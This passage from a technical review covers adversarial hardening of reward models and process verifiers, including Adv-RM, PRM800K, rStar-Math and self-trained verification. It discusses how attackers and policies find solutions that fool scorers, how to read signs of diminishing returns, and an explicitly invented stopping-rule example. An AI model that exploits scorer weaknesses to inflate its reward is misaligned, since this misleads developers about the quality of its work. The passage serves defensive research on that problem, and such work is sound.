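Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide another case, from preference training, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. They added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attacker no longer succeeded, so they stopped.

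| Case | Scorer | Rounds | Source of hard examples | Gold reference | Several rounds' scorers on one policy | Budget sweep in each round | Peak located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | Whole-answer reward model | 4 | Latest policy's answers | Larger reward model | Same starting policy, then trained | Yes, by KL | Not estimated |
| Adv-RM | Whole-answer reward model | 2 | Trained attacker | Larger reward model, model judges | Same starting policy, then trained | No | Original reward model only, at 50 to 80 training steps |
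| PRM800K | PRM | 10 | Highest-scored wrong solutions | Answer key | No, last PRM only | Last round only | No, beyond 1,860 if it exists |
| V-STaR | Outcome verifier | 3 | Policy's ordinary mistakes | Answer key or program tests | Yes, at one budget | Final system only | No, plateau |
| rStar-Math | Step preference model | 4 | Tree search | Answer key | Yes, at one budget | Last round only | No, at 64 or beyond |
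| AlphaMath | Step value model | 3 | Tree search | Answer key | No | Last round only | Possibly at 3 beams |
| ReST-MCTS | Step value model | 2 | Tree search | Answer key | No | Yes, with a changing policy | No |
| APRM | PRM | About 1,000 short turns | Error generator | Final answers | No | No | No |
| SPC | Step critic | 2 | Error writer | Human step labels | Deception rates only | No | No |
| PRIME | Token-level PRM | Every training step | Policy in training | Answer key or program tests | No | No | No |
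| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Whole-proof verifier | Several | Latest policy's proofs | Experts, final verifier | No | Last round only | No |
| Stress-test repair | PRM | 1 | Searched edits | Answer check | Yes, on edited solutions | No, best-of-4 only | No |
| AgentPRM | Step value model | 3 | Latest policy's attempts | Game result | No | Yes, with a changing policy | No |

V-STaR and rStar-Math hold the policy fixed but use only one budget. ReST-MCTS and AgentPRM test several budgets, but the policy also changes. The iterated RLHF experiment by Wolf and colleagues comes closest to combining a fixed policy with a range of budgets, but it uses a whole-answer reward model and applies optimisation pressure through training.

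Eight of the ten mathematics cases also check only final answers, so even complete curves could miss a fall in valid reasoning.

### Signs of diminishing returns, and what can mimic them

A developer can look for signs of diminishing returns in six measurements. Each sign can also have a harmless cause, one that does not mean hardening has stopped helping. In the table, a fooling solution is a wrong solution that the scorer ranks above every right solution to the same problem.

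| Sign | What to measure | Harmless cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gains in peak height | Change in peak accuracy per round, with one policy | The benchmark is near its ceiling | Use harder problems |
| Later peak, no higher accuracy | Peak budget and peak height together | The policy cannot solve the remaining problems | Compare accuracy with coverage |
| Steady gap to coverage | Coverage minus accuracy at one budget | Lucky right answers inflate coverage | Read the right-answer solutions that the scorer rejects |
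| Fewer new fooling solutions | Number per 1,000 solutions searched | The error finder has become weaker | Run it against the original scorer |
| Lost performance on earlier rounds' examples | Share of old fooling solutions that still outrank a right one | All scores have shifted | Compare rankings, not scores against a fixed threshold |
| Disagreements that are gold-label errors | Share of supposed fooling solutions that readers find right | A few problems supply most of them | Count problems, not solutions |

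Shihab and Afrin's repair experiment shows a ceiling in best-of-4 accuracy, which was already 100 per cent before the repair and so could not improve. The chance that the PRM would score a right solution above a wrong one still rose, from 88.4 per cent to between 91.5 and 93.5 per cent.

Gains can also shrink because the training problems have changed. In the generator-verifier games described in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small Gemma model improved by about 10 per cent on logic puzzles with a definite answer. With open-ended training prompts, the gains on two mathematics benchmarks were 1.6 and 2.9 per cent. It is unclear from the results how much of the difference came from verifier errors and how much from the change in prompts. A developer who adds a new source of problems between rounds would have the same difficulty explaining a drop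 in gains.

Relying on a single benchmark can also lead a developer to stop too early. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a policy to improve formal proofs, reports that most of the gains came in the first two or three rounds. One measure of proof quality was best after the second round and two others after the third, so a developer watching only the first measure would have missed a useful round. This was policy training, but a PRM's accuracy could likewise level off on algebra while still rising on geometry.

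Adv-RM is the clearest example of a later peak without higher accuracy. With real preference data, training against the adversarially trained reward model kept the policy better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as ordinary training. In the simulated setting, however, Bukharin and colleagues found that the best score improved only slightly. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 processor-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

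That could still be worthwhile. If performance stays near its maximum for longer, a developer who cannot often measure true quality has less need to stop at exactly the right time. But more search would not necessarily produce better answers.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares medium and high strengths of adversarial training for reward models. The higher strength tended to keep policies closer to their starting point, but an automated judge showed no significant preference between the two. The judge may have missed a small improvement, so this is only weak evidence that the extra strength did not help.

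Cinquin and colleagues found a gap of 7.1 points between coverage and best-of-8 accuracy. If the only "right" solutions to 3 per cent of the problems resembled Solution E, a PRM that correctly rejected them could never close 3 of those points. A gap that stays at 3 points after several rounds of retraining could therefore mean the PRM has become excellent.

The gap is also hard to compare when the policy changes. A better policy raises coverage, so the gap may stay the same even if the scorer selects many more correct solutions.

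**A drop in fooling solutions** is an easy sign to misread because it depends heavily on the error finder. Bukharin and colleagues tested several finders against the same reward model before any hardening. They counted an attack as a success only if the reward model rated the answer above average and the gold model rated it near the bottom. On unseen prompts, the trained attacker succeeded 100 per cent of the time, a policy trained for too long against the reward model succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, and synonym replacement never succeeded.

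A small change to the attacker had almost as large an effect. Its success rate on training prompts fell from 92.9 to 16.4 per cent when it gave the two reward models equal weight. A developer who made that change between rounds might wrongly think that hardening had removed most of the weaknesses.

The reward model may not have been robust even though attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds. The attacker looks for disagreement between two reward models, so it can miss mistakes they share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The failure of AgentPRM's warning system suggests that shared mistakes are a problem in practice.

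Shihab and Afrin ran into two other false signs of robustness:

- They tested the repaired PRM on edits with new wording, which succeeded on at most 1.9 per cent of problems. But these edits had succeeded on only 3.7 per cent before the repair, so the test had little room to show progress.
- With another PRM, Skywork-o1, their software could not read the step scores and returned zeros throughout. The search found no successful edits, and they discarded the result as a failed run.

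Shihab and Afrin's repaired PRM ranked solutions better, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose from 0.342 to as much as 0.385. The PRM had started to give higher scores to both right and wrong solutions. If a developer counts how many old wrong solutions score above 0.5, such a PRM will seem to have lost performance on old examples. But its best-of-N accuracy could have improved, because best-of-N depends only on the ranking.

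A similar shift could explain part of SPC's result on DeltaBench, where the critic caught fewer wrong steps after self-play but accepted many more right ones. Testing this would require comparing how well the old and new critics rank the steps. Forgetting is a more likely explanation if old wrong solutions now score higher than right solutions to the same problems.

**Errors in the gold labels.** rStar-Math stopped once nearly all the unsolved problems it checked were found to have wrong answer keys.

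A few problems with wrong keys can make it seem that only key errors remain long before this is true. Suppose 5 of 500 problems have a wrong key, and the policy finds the true answer half the time. With 1,000 samples per problem, a good scorer will appear to be fooled by 2,500 correct solutions to those five problems. If the other 495 problems yield two solutions each that really fool the scorer, the five problems account for 72 per cent of all disagreements between the scorer and the key. The developer should correct the five keys and continue, since the 990 solutions to the other problems are still useful.

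### Self-Trained Verification: scores that rise while accuracy stalls

Rising scores with flat accuracy are a more direct warning than any of these signs. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) studies this problem in loops where a verifier criticises a solution and a generator revises it, until the verifier accepts the solution or the revisions run out. When the verifier was untrained, its scores rose across revisions while accuracy stalled.

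Their remedy uses the fact that an error is easier to find with a reference solution at hand. A verifier might accept Solution D because all its equations are true. If it can also see a solution that gives 14 as the numerator, it only has to notice that Solution D gives the denominator. Training works as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution to a training problem.
2. The verifier, without the reference, writes a verdict and feedback.
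3. A copy of the model that can see the reference calculates how likely it would be to write each next word.
4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards that copy's, and also rewards correct verdicts.

The verifier works without the reference at test time. Its training uses feedback it generates itself, which seems to matter, since simply training it to imitate finished feedback from the better-informed copy brought no gain.

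Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as generator and verifier on two sets of about 150 mathematics problems. The model had solved the "Hard" problems in under 20 per cent of its attempts, and the "Hardest" in none of 32. After up to 20 revisions with the trained verifier, accuracy was 27.4 per cent on the Hard set and 5.5 per cent on the Hardest set. With the untrained verifier, accuracy on the Hard set was 20.6 per cent. The reported gains of up to a factor of two therefore start from low accuracy.

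The gains were larger on science questions, which they divided by difficulty in the same way.

| Set-up | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 8B generator, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| 8B generator, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| 8B generator, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| 32B generator, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| 235B generator, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The comparison with the larger models is not entirely fair, because they had no chance to revise. The contrast between the trained and untrained verifiers is more convincing.

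Better verdicts explain part of the improvement, and better feedback also helped. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of mathematics solutions, the trained verifier's acceptances were right three to five times as often. Wu and Raghunathan also replaced all verdicts with the true ones and compared kinds of feedback on the Hard set. Results were 5.2 points higher with the untrained verifier's comments than with a generic message that the solution was wrong, and training added another 3.2 points.

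They also tried a version of the meta-verifier from DeepSeekMath-V2, using GPT-5.2 to grade the feedback, and found little effect. DeepSeek trained the original on experts' ratings, so this result does not show that the original failed.

The most relevant result for diminishing returns came from training the generator. Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and continued training it inside the revision loop, with the trained verifier frozen. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on the Hard set and from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the Hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training brought no gain, so the plateau was due to the training method rather than the model.

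Even with this system, further revision eventually lowered some results. Wu and Raghunathan ran many independent loops per problem and measured the chance that at least one of k loops held a correct answer. For larger k, this chance rose over the first revisions and later fell, and it peaked later on harder problems. They report only one round of training the verifier and generator, so it is unknown whether a second would move the peak.

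### A stopping rule

A developer can turn these signs into a rule before the first hardening round:

1. Choose a set of unseen test problems, a frozen policy, the largest search budget of interest and the smallest gain worth another round.
2. After each round, compare the new scorer with the previous one at that budget, using the same fresh pool of solutions for both.
3. Continue if the 95 per cent interval for the gain includes the smallest useful gain or anything higher.
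4. If the whole interval is below it, check for the harmless causes.
5. If a check fails, fix the cause and run another round. If all of them pass, stop.

In this invented example, the developer has 2,000 test problems, a largest budget of 256 samples and a smallest useful gain of 1 percentage point. The original scorer's accuracy peaks at 70 per cent with 32 samples and falls to 66 per cent with 256. At the start of each round, the error finder searches for solutions that fool the scorer, and the last two columns give the number it finds per 1,000 searched.

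| Round | Problems gained | Problems lost | Gain at 256, in points (95% interval) | Peak | Found against current scorer | Found against original scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 60 | 5.0 (3.6 to 6.4) | 64, 72.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 2.5 (1.3 to 3.7) | 128, 73.9% | 18 | 41 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | 128, 74.0% | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 26 | 22 | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | 128, 74.0% | 11 | 43 |

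The first two rounds are clearly worthwhile. After the third, the interval is entirely below 1 point and the finder has identified only 2 fooling solutions per 1,000, so hardening seems to be finished.

But the finder now finds only 6 per 1,000 against the original scorer, down from about 40. The developer discovers that a new length limit has been cutting off most long solutions. The third round had too few useful examples to be a fair test, so the developer removes the limit and runs a fourth round.

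This time the finder works normally, but the gain is again too small. The developer makes the remaining checks:

- Coverage at 256 is 88 per cent, so the benchmark is not near its ceiling.
- Readers examine one disagreement from each of 50 problems and find only three wrong keys.
- The scorer still ranks 96 per cent of the old fooling solutions below a right one.

The finder still turns up 11 solutions per 1,000 that fool the reward model, but the developer stops because retraining on them loses almost as many problems as it gains.

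This rule works only with a large test set. With 500 problems and the same rates of gains and losses, the interval after the fourth round would run from −1.2 to 1.6 points. The rule would then require another round, even though the true gain might be zero.

An equal-data control can justify stopping sooner. If ordinary new solutions had produced the same 2.5-point gain in the second round, the developer could have skipped the search for solutions that fool the reward model.

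The rule applies only to the current method of hardening. With coverage at 88 per cent and accuracy at 74 per cent, a perfect scorer could still add 14 points. A different kind of supervision might recover some of those points, as it did for Wu and Raghunathan. A different search rule with the same PRM might also recover some, as Fadeeva and colleagues found.
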